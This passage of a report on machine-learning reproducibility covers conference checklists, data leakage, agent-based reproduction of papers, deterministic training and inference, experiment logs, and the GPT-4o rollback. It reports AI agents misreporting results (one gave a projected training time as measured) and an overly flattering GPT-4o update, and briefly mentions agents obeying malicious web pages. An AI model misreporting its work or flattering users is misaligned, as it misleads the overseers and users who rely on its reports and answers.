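The improvement may since have stopped. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, found that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five conferences they examined. Three of those conferences are also in Coakley and colleagues' data, and at one of the three, ICLR, the decline dates back to 2023.

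### Whether conference checklists helped

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) describes three measures that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, introduced in 2019: a code submission policy, a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers, and a checklist for authors. On the checklist, authors had to state whether their paper included details that others would need to reproduce it. AAAI and IJCAI adopted checklists in 2021, and ICML did in 2023. ICLR has had only an optional reproducibility statement since 2022.

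Coakley and colleagues tested whether documentation improved faster afterwards. They fitted trend lines before and after each introduction for seven items at five conferences, which gave 35 comparisons. The trend was steeper afterwards in 15, fewer than the 17 or 18 expected by chance. The clearest exception was at NeurIPS, where the share of papers describing their hardware had been growing by less than one percentage point a year and grew by nearly 12 points a year afterwards.

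So there is no evidence that checklists sped up the improvement overall, and much of it began before they existed. But the test could easily miss a real effect. Once 90% of papers use open data, that share cannot keep growing at its old pace, even with a checklist. ICML had only two years of data after its checklist began. The comparison also cannot show whether existing trends would have continued without checklists. The jump in hardware descriptions suggests that a checklist can work where authors had not thought to include something.

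### Results that rerun exactly and are still wrong

A rerun repeats any mistakes in the original analysis. Data leakage is a common one, and Kapoor and Narayanan divide it into eight types in three groups. In the first group, the researchers fail to separate the training and test data, for instance by leaving copies of the same record in both. In the second, the model uses an input it should not have, such as the antibiotic orders in Epic's sepsis model. In the third, the test cases differ from those the claim is about. For example, a model meant for new patients might be tested on other images of the patients it was trained on.

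Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is the prediction of civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. They found 12 papers that tested their predictions on separate data and had shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these four were the only ones that reported a large advantage for complex models.

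In one of the four papers, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, which let information pass between the two. Two others reused a filled-in dataset incorrectly, and the fourth used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. Correcting the errors eliminated the advantage in three papers and reduced the lead in AUC from 0.14 to 0.01 in the other.

All four papers would have scored well for documentation, but running their released code would have repeated the leakage. According to Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers. Sharing the code still mattered, but only because Kapoor and Narayanan read it as well as running it, and so found the errors.

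In 2023 the Princeton researchers counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. Their list, last updated in May 2024, has 648 papers in 30 fields. This growth doesn't show that leakage is becoming more common, because the list grows whenever someone publishes a new review of errors. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of the papers. The list gives a total, not a rate, and the total is probably well below the true number because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code.

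To catch leakage earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form called a model info sheet. Researchers have to explain why the test data stayed separate from the training data, why each input is legitimate and why the test cases suit the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan tried the form on the four civil-war papers and concluded that it would have exposed every error, but they already knew what the errors were. Also, without the code and data, a reader cannot check whether the answers are true.

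### Using AI agents to reproduce papers

AI agents can now do much of the work of rerunning an experiment. CORE-Bench (2024) tests whether agents can run code that is known to work and report the results. PaperBench (2025) withholds the code and tests whether they can replicate 20 papers from scratch. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models have effectively saturated CORE-Bench.

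*RECLAIM* tests whether agents can reproduce one central result, within a set tolerance, from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, using whatever the authors released. When this included code, data and trained weights, the best agent succeeded with 41% of papers. When the weights were missing and the agent had to train the model, the best rate was 27%, and without the code it was 15%. Lack of computing time was rarely the problem, as failed attempts used on average only 29% of the time allowed. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the main error was that the agent wrote the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers.

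Wang and colleagues report much higher rates. Four models reproduced an average of 76% of results from the original code, and the strongest, Claude Opus 5, reproduced 89%. These figures are compatible with those of Salunkhe and colleagues, who tested four weaker models and did not first confirm that people could reproduce the results, so some failures may be due to problems in the papers. Wang and colleagues used only the 1,029 results that their human reproducers had already matched.

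They also tested whether better artefacts would help. An agent repaired each paper's code and added a working software setup, scripts for launching each experiment and a guide explaining its choices. New agents given this package reproduced 93% of the results on average, and the weakest model improved the most, from 68% to 91%. This fits what Momeni and colleagues saw when people had a ready-made software environment. Preparing a package cost about $140 per paper in model fees. Packages can also preserve or introduce mistakes. In the first round of tests, the packages turned 813 failures into successes but 136 successes into failures.

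An agent's report of success needs checking, even when its number matches the published one. In one case, an agent measured a training time of 32.5 seconds but reported 206, a projection for the full dataset. In the first round with original code, a separate AI auditor rejected 173 of the 869 matching results from Gemini 3.8 Flash, mostly because of evidence in the code and logs, and 43 of the 961 from Opus 5. Two people then reviewed 818 results and judged 39 invalid. The auditor had caught 31 of those and had wrongly rejected only four valid results.

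With that kind of check, agents make rerunning much cheaper. An attempt to run one paper's original code cost about $11 to $97 in model fees, depending on the model, excluding computing hardware and auditing. A success backed by logs is good evidence that the artefacts work, but a failure is much weaker evidence against a paper, particularly if the agent gave up early.

### When nobody else can rerun the experiment

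Some experiments are impractical for outsiders to repeat because the data are private, the model is proprietary or the training costs too much. In September 2026, Hicsonmez and colleagues proposed that conferences ask for verifiability rather than reproducibility in such cases, meaning that reviewers can at least check the evidence behind a reported number.

Authors would submit the logs of the experiments behind their paper's main claims, including curves showing how training progressed, so that reviewers can see whether they fit the reported results. They would also submit the model's saved outputs and the code that turns them into a score. A reviewer would run this code and compare the score with the one in the paper. The conference would publish the outcome of each check beside the paper, including "unavailable" if the authors submitted nothing. In a trial with five experienced reviewers,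 recalculating a score took about five minutes with a short script and 45 minutes to an hour with a long one.

Passing both checks makes it likely that the experiment took place and that the researchers calculated the score correctly. It is much weaker evidence than a rerun, because researchers could forge the output files, and logs do not fully guard against leakage or a manipulated dataset. These checks would not have exposed the problem with Epic's model, because recalculating its score with Epic's own definition of sepsis would have given the same misleadingly high AUC.

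The proposal would still catch mistakes that currently go unnoticed, and it would add little work for authors who already keep logs. AI companies could also adopt part of it. A developer that will not release a model could publish the model's answers to a public test and the scoring code, so that outsiders could check the score without access to the model.

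## Making a training run repeatable

Published outputs and scoring code let outsiders check a score, but when a model misbehaves, the developer's engineers have to find out which file, setting or accident is responsible. To do that, they have to retrain the model, changing one thing at a time, which works only if retraining with nothing changed gives the same model. Keeping the code, data and seed is often not enough, because hardware and staff also introduce variation.

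### Where the variation comes from

The initial weights are random, and a seed fixes them only if the program draws its random numbers in the same order. If an engineer inserts a layer near the start of the network, the same seed will usually give the later layers different initial weights.

The order of the examples and any data augmentation need seeds too. Augmentation alters training examples at random to add variety, for instance by cropping or flipping pictures. These steps may use a different random number generator from the one that set the initial weights. PyTorch is a widely used library for training neural networks, and its guide *Reproducibility* (2026) has separate instructions for seeding PyTorch's own generator, Python's, NumPy's and those of the worker processes that load data. A team that seeds only PyTorch's generator can start two runs from identical weights and still train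 them on different crops.

PyTorch's developers do not guarantee identical results across releases, across platforms, or between CPUs and GPUs, even when every seed is the same. A library that PyTorch uses can also time several algorithms and pick the fastest. Timings fluctuate, so the same program on the same machine may use a different algorithm on the next run.

People change long training runs while they are in progress. Engineers watch the loss, the number that measures the model's mistakes, and when it jumps they may go back to an earlier saved copy, skip some of the data or make each adjustment to the weights smaller. The original settings file doesn't include these changes, so running it again produces a different model. To repeat the run, the team needs to know what each person changed and at which training step.

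### Why the order of addition matters

With all of this under control, a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI training, can still give different outputs for identical inputs. The cause is rounding. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

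- If it starts with the large number, 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again.
- If it starts with the small numbers, 4 + 4 = 8. Then 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

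A GPU divides a long sum among many small processors working at once. In the fastest method, each adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes. The finishing order varies slightly from run to run, which changes the rounding. In language models this mostly affects the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust each weight. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated one such calculation ten times on identical inputs. The largest deviation in the results averaged between 0.0002 and 0.0005, depending on the type of calculation. Fixing the order of addition reduced it to zero. These differences are small, but they can build up because each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced.

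### Batch size in a model that serves many users

A trained model answers questions without a backward pass. Thinking Machines Lab found that a typical language model gives identical results when it processes an identical group of requests twice. But users who repeat a question often get a different answer, even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token.

The main cause is the batch size. A server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch, which gets larger when the server is busy. Kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU, split sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the rounding. The content of the other requests does not seem to matter. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports experiments in which changing the number of requests in a batch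 sometimes changed a result, but changing their wording never did.

Thinking Machines Lab tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Rounding can change the choice of token only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but a single changed token can alter the rest of the answer.

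The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were now identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

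This variation also affects safety tests. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B with harmful requests at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference. Across five seeds, the model gave identical text for only 73.4% of the prompts, though different wording does not necessarily mean that a refusal became compliance. Variation also makes faults harder to recognise, because engineers who see an answer change cannot immediately tell whether the cause is a bug, such as the one in Anthropic's compiler, or an ordinary change in load.

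### Faster and more complete fixes

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models, have since added deterministic modes based on the same idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the SGLang version.

One weakness of this approach is that it can slow down other users' requests. In a test for *LLM-42* (2026), adding a single request that needed determinism forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%. The researchers propose running the fast kernels first, then checking the answer and redoing any part that fails. *CoRun* (2026) describes padding every batch to a fixed shape instead, so that most of the ordinary fast kernels always split their sums the same way.

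The other weakness is that the deterministic modes do not always work. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the raw scores a model gives every possible next token, bit for bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic set-ups they tested passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some. When only the batch changed, 193 to 256 of 296 comparisons matched, depending on the set-up. A mismatch need not change the answer, but a team cannot assume that a deterministic mode works for its own model. Qin and colleagues' own server, which has a formal proof of determinism, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It was faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than SGLang's.

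The speed penalty may soon matter much less. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) kept most of the fast kernels and fixed only the values that decide which kernel the server uses. Generating each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. Operators have to tune the system to their own traffic, since settings tuned for different traffic can make it about four times slower. In the same paper's tests of standard SGLang, changing only the load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

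Image generators have the same problem, but nobody appears to have tested an equivalent fix for them, according to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026).

### A procedure for repeatable training

1. Fix the seeds. Set one for every random-number generator, including those in the data-loading processes, and save them with the results. This takes a few lines of code and has almost no effect on speed.

2. Pin the environment. Record and lock the versions of the libraries and drivers, the model of GPU and the way the work is divided among the GPUs. Strnad, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2025), in *A Configuration-First Framework for Reproducible, Low-Code Machine Learning*, built a system that keeps versions of the code, data, settings and environment together. For the radio-location tasks they studied, it needed about as much time and memory as ordinary workflows. The main cost comes later, when the team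 must choose between delaying an upgrade and losing the ability to repeat old runs.

3. Freeze the data. Keep a read-only copy of exactly what went into training, after any cleaning or filtering, along with a checksum (a short code computed from the files that reveals any change). This costs storage, and privacy law may require the team to delete some records later, after which it can no longer repeat the run exactly.

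4. Choose deterministic operations. PyTorch has a switch that replaces non-deterministic operations where it can and stops with an error where it cannot. Its warning-only setting is not enough, because the fast attention kernels then print a warning and carry on as before. Engineers should also turn off the feature that times algorithms and picks the fastest. This step can slow training considerably.

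5. Save checkpoints with the full training state. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. The weights are enough to use the model but not to resume training exactly. That also requires the step number, the position in the data, the state of every random-number generator and the optimiser's memory of recent adjustments. With Adam, a common optimiser, this memory holds two numbers for every weight, so a full checkpoint takes at least three times the space of the weights alone if all the numbers have the same precision.

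6. Verify with a short duplicate run. Train for a few hundred steps twice from the same start and check that the weights match bit for bit. Then stop a run halfway, resume it from its checkpoint and compare again, which will reveal anything missing from the saved state. In a run of 100,000 steps, a 300-step duplicate adds 0.3% to the computing cost.

How much the fourth step slows training depends mostly on attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. Qiang and colleagues found that fixing the order of addition in a widely used attention kernel reduced the speed of its backward pass by up to 37.9%, while making other operations deterministic usually slows them little. If that backward pass normally takes a fifth of training time, the worst case would lengthen training by about 12%. Qiang and colleagues also rescheduled the work, which made whole model blocks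 about 5% faster on average than with the existing deterministic kernel.

*FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) rounds each partial result to a whole number of very small units before adding. Whole numbers give the same total in any order, so no processor has to wait its turn. On one type of GPU, its deterministic backward pass ran 5% faster than the fastest non-deterministic one. Repeatability can slow ordinary processors too. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes Intel's warning that making its mathematics library always use the same type of instructions can more than halve the library's speed.

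The sixth step takes little effort and is worth doing even after the other five. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reran a language model within the same program and found that only 30% of positions in the text matched exactly. PyTorch's deterministic mode did not help. The paper traced the variation to one attention component, and disabling it made every position match with no loss of speed. PyTorch's guide lists that component as deterministic when it produces outputs, so reading the documentation would not have revealed the fault.

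### When statistical agreement is enough

Exact repetition is worth the effort when the question is about one particular model. An engineer tracing a sudden jump in the loss needs to reproduce that jump. An investigator checking whether removing a suspect file would have prevented a failure also needs an exact repeat.

For claims about a method, such as "this design makes fewer errors", statistical agreement across several seeds, within a margin chosen beforehand, is better evidence than an exact repeat. An exact repeat uses the same seed, so it can't show whether the original result was due to a lucky one. Statistical agreement is also the best anyone can achieve if the original hardware no longer exists.

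Teams can leave deterministic operations off while comparing designs and switch them on for the run that will produce the model they intend to release.

### How unrepeatable training leads to failures in use

If a team cannot repeat a training run, it is risky to assume that a new run with the same test score is close enough to the old one, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test set but behave differently elsewhere. The data do not contain enough information to determine which of these models training produces, so the result depends on arbitrary factors such as the random seed.

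D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies scored nearly the same on ordinary pictures, but their scores varied far more on some kinds of blurred or otherwise damaged pictures. Among ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Ten copies of a skin-condition model varied more in accuracy for some skin types than they did overall, but for most skin types the small number of pictures could explain the difference. The evidence of a real effect was stronger for one skin type, though D'Amour and colleagues treat that evidence as exploratory.

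Their language experiment used 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, made by following each of five initial training runs with 20 further runs. On a test of identifying which person a pronoun refers to, the versions all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. But they differed widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between their choices and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and was almost unrelated to accuracy.

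With underspecification, one retrained copy of a model can be safe and the next unsafe, even though nobody changed the data. In the lender's model, by contrast, the skewed file would push every retrained copy in the same direction.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) suggests that the problem persists in large language models. The researchers fine-tuned two models, or trained them further on a smaller dataset, and saved 150 versions. Models with the same data and settings but different seeds received different harmfulness scores. A company whose fine-tuned model passes a safety test therefore cannot assume that a version retrained next month would also pass.

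Larger models may give more consistent results across random seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much the predictions of models trained from different seeds differed over the course of training. The models first became more alike and then moved apart, and only the larger ones later grew more alike again. Predictions differed more for rare words than for common ones, so an average over ordinary text can hide larger differences on unusual subjects.

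Suppose a supplier tests its eye-disease model on a new camera and the model works. Six months later the supplier adds some data and retrains the model. The new version gets the same score on the standard test, but the supplier skips the camera test, and the model misses cases in clinics that use that camera. Skipping that test is the direct error, but unrepeatable training makes the fault last longer, as it did at the lender. Engineers who could repeat both runs could retrain without the new data, or with the new data and another seed, and see which change restored performance.

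Repeatability alone would not have protected the patients, since an exact rerun would have produced the same faulty model. The supplier needed to test each new version under real conditions. It should also have kept the old weights, which cost little to store and would have let it restore the working version without retraining.

Non-determinism can also ruin training directly. In reinforcement learning for language models, one program generates answers and another uses them to calculate changes to the weights. If the two programs round numbers differently, the second is in effect training the model on answers from a slightly different model. In one Thinking Machines Lab experiment, the model's performance collapsed partway through training. Performance stayed stable when the engineers either made the two programs' results match exactly or applied a statistical correction for the mismatch.

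### Runs that nobody can afford to repeat

Training the largest models takes thousands of GPUs, and developers cannot normally justify doing it twice to check the records. They can still make the run deterministic and repeat parts of it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made training deterministic for its V4 models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its engineers wrote deterministic, batch-invariant kernels for both training and use, with what they describe as minimal loss of speed. For example, each processor keeps its own subtotal during the attention backward pass, and the system adds the subtotals in a fixed order. DeepSeek says it did this because determinism helps engineers debug hardware and software and find the numerical cause of a sudden jump in the loss.

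A partial rerun starts from one full checkpoint and continues to the next. If the resulting weights match the saved ones bit for bit, the records for that stretch, including those of any human interventions, are almost certainly complete. Otherwise, something is missing from the records or a machine made an error. Running the same stretch on other machines of the same type can help show which. Engineers can also repeat the stretch before a jump in the loss without a suspect batch of data to see whether the jump disappears.

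Repeating a few randomly chosen stretches of a run can easily miss unrecorded changes. Suppose a run lasted 100 days, with a checkpoint each day, and staff made unrecorded changes on five of those days. Repeating ten days chosen at random would take a tenth of the original compute and have only a 42% chance of including any of the five. It is better to start with the days when the loss jumped, a machine failed or somebody restarted the run. Repeating even one day may require a large cluster, because spreading the work over fewer GPUs can change the order in which numbers are added and so alter the result.

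Partial reruns cannot show how the model would have turned out with another seed, because every repeated stretch builds on the original starting weights. Developers can get some idea by training several small models with different seeds, but Fehlauer and colleagues' results suggest that small models vary more between seeds than large ones do. Repeating only the fine-tuning is much cheaper and shows how much that stage varies, but it misses variation from the initial training, which D'Amour and colleagues found had its own effect on BERT's use of stereotypes. If developers have trained a model only once, nobody knows how much of its behaviour is due to chance, so safety tests on it apply to that set of weights and not to the training method.

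## Keeping records of experiments and model changes

Nobody can repeat a training run without knowing what the engineers did the first time. An experiment log records the code, data, settings, environment, results and human interventions for each training or evaluation run. Engineers use it to trace a fault to the change that introduced it, and people who were not there can use it to find out why the team made that change.

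### What a usable log contains

The record below is invented. It shows how a careful analyst might have logged the lender's retraining in March.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Loan model 4.2, run 317, 14 March |
| Code version | Commit 8e41c7, no uncommitted edits |
| Dataset fingerprint | past_loans.csv, checksum 5b0f9d; self-employed borrowers exported from the collections department |
| Settings | settings-12.yaml |
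| Seeds | 7 for every random-number generator |
| Environment | Software image 3fa2, all library versions locked |
| Hardware | One Nvidia H100 GPU |
| Metrics | AUC 0.93 on the test set; approval rate 61% for salaried and 9% for self-employed applicants |
| Checkpoints | Every 1,000 steps; final weights in models/4.2 |
| Failures | Stopped at step 4,100 because the disk was full; resumed from step 4,000 |
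| Interventions | Step 9,000: analyst halved the learning rate because the loss had jumped twice. No jumps since. |

A commit is a saved state of the code with its own identifier. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights. Either the source of the file or the gap between the approval rates might have prompted somebody to object before the model went into service.

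In their tests of reproducibility, Wang and colleagues also required a link from each score to the raw outputs and the procedure used to score them. They kept trial runs separate from the runs that counted, and asked for a reason whenever a new run replaced an old one. Without that rule, a team can rerun an experiment until it gets the result it wants and log only the last attempt.

Failures are worth logging even when nothing is under investigation. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training on 504 GPUs that ended abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours, or once every 56.2 hours. A standard formula turns that figure into the interval between checkpoints that wastes the least time:

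T = √(2δM)

Here δ is the time taken to save a checkpoint and M is the average time between failures. Saving took between 18 and 32 seconds. At 30 seconds, T is about 58 minutes. The team saved every 2.2 hours in an early phase and later every 81.5 minutes. The formula assumes that failures happen at random, which was only roughly true because staff deliberately ended some runs just after a checkpoint. Saving too rarely can waste a lot of computing time. In *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026), one silent hang wasted about 130 GPU-hours, most of it finished work that was lost because the software saved only at the end of each pass through the data.

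### What tracking tools record

Software can fill in most of the table. MLflow, a widely used tracking tool, can automatically save the settings, metrics and trained model for the machine-learning libraries it supports, along with the time of the run and usually the commit. DVC versions datasets alongside the code, so a commit also identifies the data. Strnad and colleagues, whose framework uses DVC, keep every setting in a version-controlled text file. A changed setting then shows up as a changed line, which a colleague can question before the run starts.

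These tools have gaps. A commit leaves out any edits the analyst had not yet committed. A checksum shows that a file has changed, but not that half of it came from the collections department. Strnad and colleagues also point out that the features needed for repeatable runs are optional on many platforms, so a team may discover only after a failure that nobody had switched them on.

People still have to write down why they ran an experiment, what they expected, why they intervened and what they concluded. Marin, an open AI project, keeps some of these explanations on discussion pages. Several of its public run reports contain little more than a title and a link to such a page "for narrative".

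The written part of a record matters more for investigating an experiment than for rerunning it. When Wang and colleagues removed one component at a time from their reproduction packages, success fell most without the repaired code or the software setup, and less without the written guide. An agent can rerun an experiment without knowing why its designers chose a setting, but an investigator needs the reason to judge whether the choice was careless.

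### Tracing a fault by halving

Suppose a model worked in January and fails in June, and the log lists 64 changes in between. An engineer rebuilds the model as it stood after change 32. If that version works, one of changes 33 to 64 introduced the fault, and if it fails, one of changes 1 to 32 did. The engineer then tests the middle of the range that contains the fault, and repeats this until one change is left. Each test halves the number of changes that could be responsible, so six tests find the right one, because 2⁶ = 64. Testing the versions one after another could take 63 tests.

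Six runs are enough only if the runs are repeatable. If the fault lowers the score by about as much as the score varies between runs, each version needs about 16 runs, by the earlier calculation for comparing a rerun with the original. Testing six versions and the January one used for comparison therefore takes 112 runs. Each test still has a 20% chance of missing a real difference. If three of the six versions contain the fault, the chance of detecting it in all three is about 0.8³, or 51%, and one miss sends the search into the wrong half. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 34 runs of each version, or 238 in all. That many runs is practical for a model that trains in ten minutes, but not for one that takes a week.

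Missing records can stop the search altogether. If nobody kept the data behind versions 17 to 47, the engineer cannot rebuild any of them. They can show that version 16 works and version 48 fails, but not which of the 32 versions from 17 to 48 introduced the failure.

The method also assumes that a single change caused the fault. If change 10 was harmless until change 50 was made, the search will end at change 50. Reversing change 50 will fix the fault, but nobody will learn that change 10 contributed to it.

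### Meta's logbook for OPT-175B

In 2022 Meta released the logbook its engineers had kept while training OPT-175B, a language model designed to roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) summarises the two months of training on 992 GPUs. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the engineers took more than 100 machines out of service. When the loss rose sharply, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. They also tightened a limit on how far one step could move the weights, tried a simpler optimiser and abandoned it, and switched to a newer version of a training library partway through.

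Outsiders used the records in ways Meta had not. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, used the published speed and the dates to calculate that the system was doing useful training only 51.7% to 58.9% of the time. The range is wide because one source gives 56 days of training and the calendar gives 63, and Lockwood had not searched the 114 pages of records to account for the missing week. Free-text records can be detailed but slow to search. *Unicron* (2024) compared OPT's failures with those on Alibaba's cloud, where a group of 128 GPUs typically failed one to seven times a week, and found the same pattern of infrequent but disruptive interruptions.

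Slides for a June 2026 talk on sam.onl (2026) still show OPT's restarts, beside figures for Meta's later Llama 3 405B. That model's training failed 419 times in 54 days, and software handled 99% of the recoveries. Automatic recovery saves engineers a lot of work, but nobody is there to write down what happened, so the software has to log it.

### OLMo and Marin

OLMo is a series of language models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, Ai2 releases the models with their training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs. Heineman (2026), in *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, lists ways researchers use these materials, such as tracing a model's behaviour to its training data and studying how it gains and loses knowledge during training. Researchers could do neither with the final weights alone. Ai2 (2025)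 also offers OlmoTrace, which finds training documents containing the same text as a model's answer. A match shows that the model may have learned the words from that document, but it does not prove that the document produced the answer.

The project remains active, and in October 2026 Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, open software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. But Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, by a researcher who left the project in 2026, concedes that its models performed far below frontier models. The best-documented models are therefore not the ones most people use.

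Marin began at Stanford's CRFM, which also runs the transparency index. It publishes its experiments while they are under way, including its mistakes. Its largest fully described run, which one researcher mostly looked after alone, trained a model with 32 billion weights, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

Early in that run the loss kept jumping. According to Marin's report on the episode, a team member posted the curve and received plenty of conflicting advice. Some outsiders said the model was doomed, and others said the jumps were acceptable. The team still had to find the answer by experiment. Several mild remedies failed, and the jumps stopped after the team added a normalisation step to the model's attention component. Marin's retrospective also says that somebody had accidentally switched off one of the safeguards between about steps 74,000 and 80,000,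 which may have made the instability worse.

A later fault appeared in the last stage of training, when the team used a mixture with more high-quality data. The resulting model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, because questions from the test had got into the training data. This kind of leakage usually raises a score, but the leaked questions were in a different format from the standard test, and the model did unusually badly on the standard format. The team had by then changed its code to leave out the file with the questions, but the computing cluster was still using a copy of the dataset saved before the change. Anyone who checked only the current code would have concluded that the data were clean. A fingerprint of the files that the run loaded would have revealed the mismatch.

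The team went back to the checkpoint at step 160,000 and repeated the last 32,000 steps with different mathematics data and a better shuffling method. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1. The team changed the data and the shuffling at the same time, and added some programming data later, so it is impossible to tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from removing the test questions.

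### Records for systems in use

After release, every answer should be traceable to a version number that covers the model's weights and everything else that affects the answer. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues recount that xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. A log that tracked only new weights would not have included that change.

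Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the data, feedback and training methods used for each new version, along with any changes to the surrounding code. It also makes sense to record the test results, who approved the release and how to restore the previous version.

AI agents also need activity logs, and Ezell and colleagues want a separate one for each component, including the filters and any second model that checks the first model's answers. If an agent follows instructions on a malicious web page, the filter's log shows whether the page went through the filter. The logs will still miss some events. For example, a browser agent's log may consist of screenshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

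### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering GPT-4o update is a good test of what release records can do, because the company described its process in some detail. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers typically test many small training changes separately, combine them into one model and evaluate it. The April update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

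The new model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but nothing in the release process measured flattery. Some of the company's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify the problem as flattery. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results and released the update.

So the people who made the decision had a warning, though a vague one. A measured rise in flattery would have been harder to dismiss than a feeling. But at the time OpenAI did not treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, so it is less certain that better information would have stopped this one.

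The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Having a working earlier version limited the harm to a few days, even though nobody had established the cause. To find it, engineers would have to train models with different combinations of the changes. The number of combinations doubles with each added change, from eight for three changes to 1,024 for ten.

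Users had much less information. OpenAI did not proactively announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes gave too little detail about what had changed. In a forum thread, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user asked for "a simple change log" to read before an update arrives. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, had called the company's first explanation of the withdrawal "relatively thin", and compared the fuller account that followed to a good report on a service outage.

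OpenAI committed to adding flattery tests to its release process, letting behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and giving more weight to its testers' impressions. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early, and to publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones. It made these commitments a week after the update, so they are not evidence that the new process works.

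### How logs fail

A log that includes only the experiments that worked is misleading. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* includes disappointing results, such as tests of reformatted text from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange that brought no major improvement. But staff curate the list by hand, and it omits any experiment without a run or a report. Marin's *Pre-training under infinite compute* releases the logs of about 2,000 runs and mentions that many smaller ones came first to build intuition. Readers therefore cannot count how many ideas the researchers tried before choosing which to report.

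Recording a prediction before the run makes it harder to drop an awkward result. Marin did this for its Delphi models, and the model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* reports that the forecast came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss. Marin also registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before training a model with 129 billion weights, and the final loss was slightly lower (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*).

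Records can also differ from what happened, as with Marin's cached dataset and accounts written from memory. The Marin team wrote its retrospective on an earlier model after the run and warns that it may contain minor inaccuracies as a result. For the 32-billion model, the report on the jumps gives about 6.5 billion tokens of training for the recovery after the fix, while the later retrospective gives about 10 billion. The two may define recovery differently, but a reader can't tell. Software should record events as they happen, and people should add their reasons the same day.

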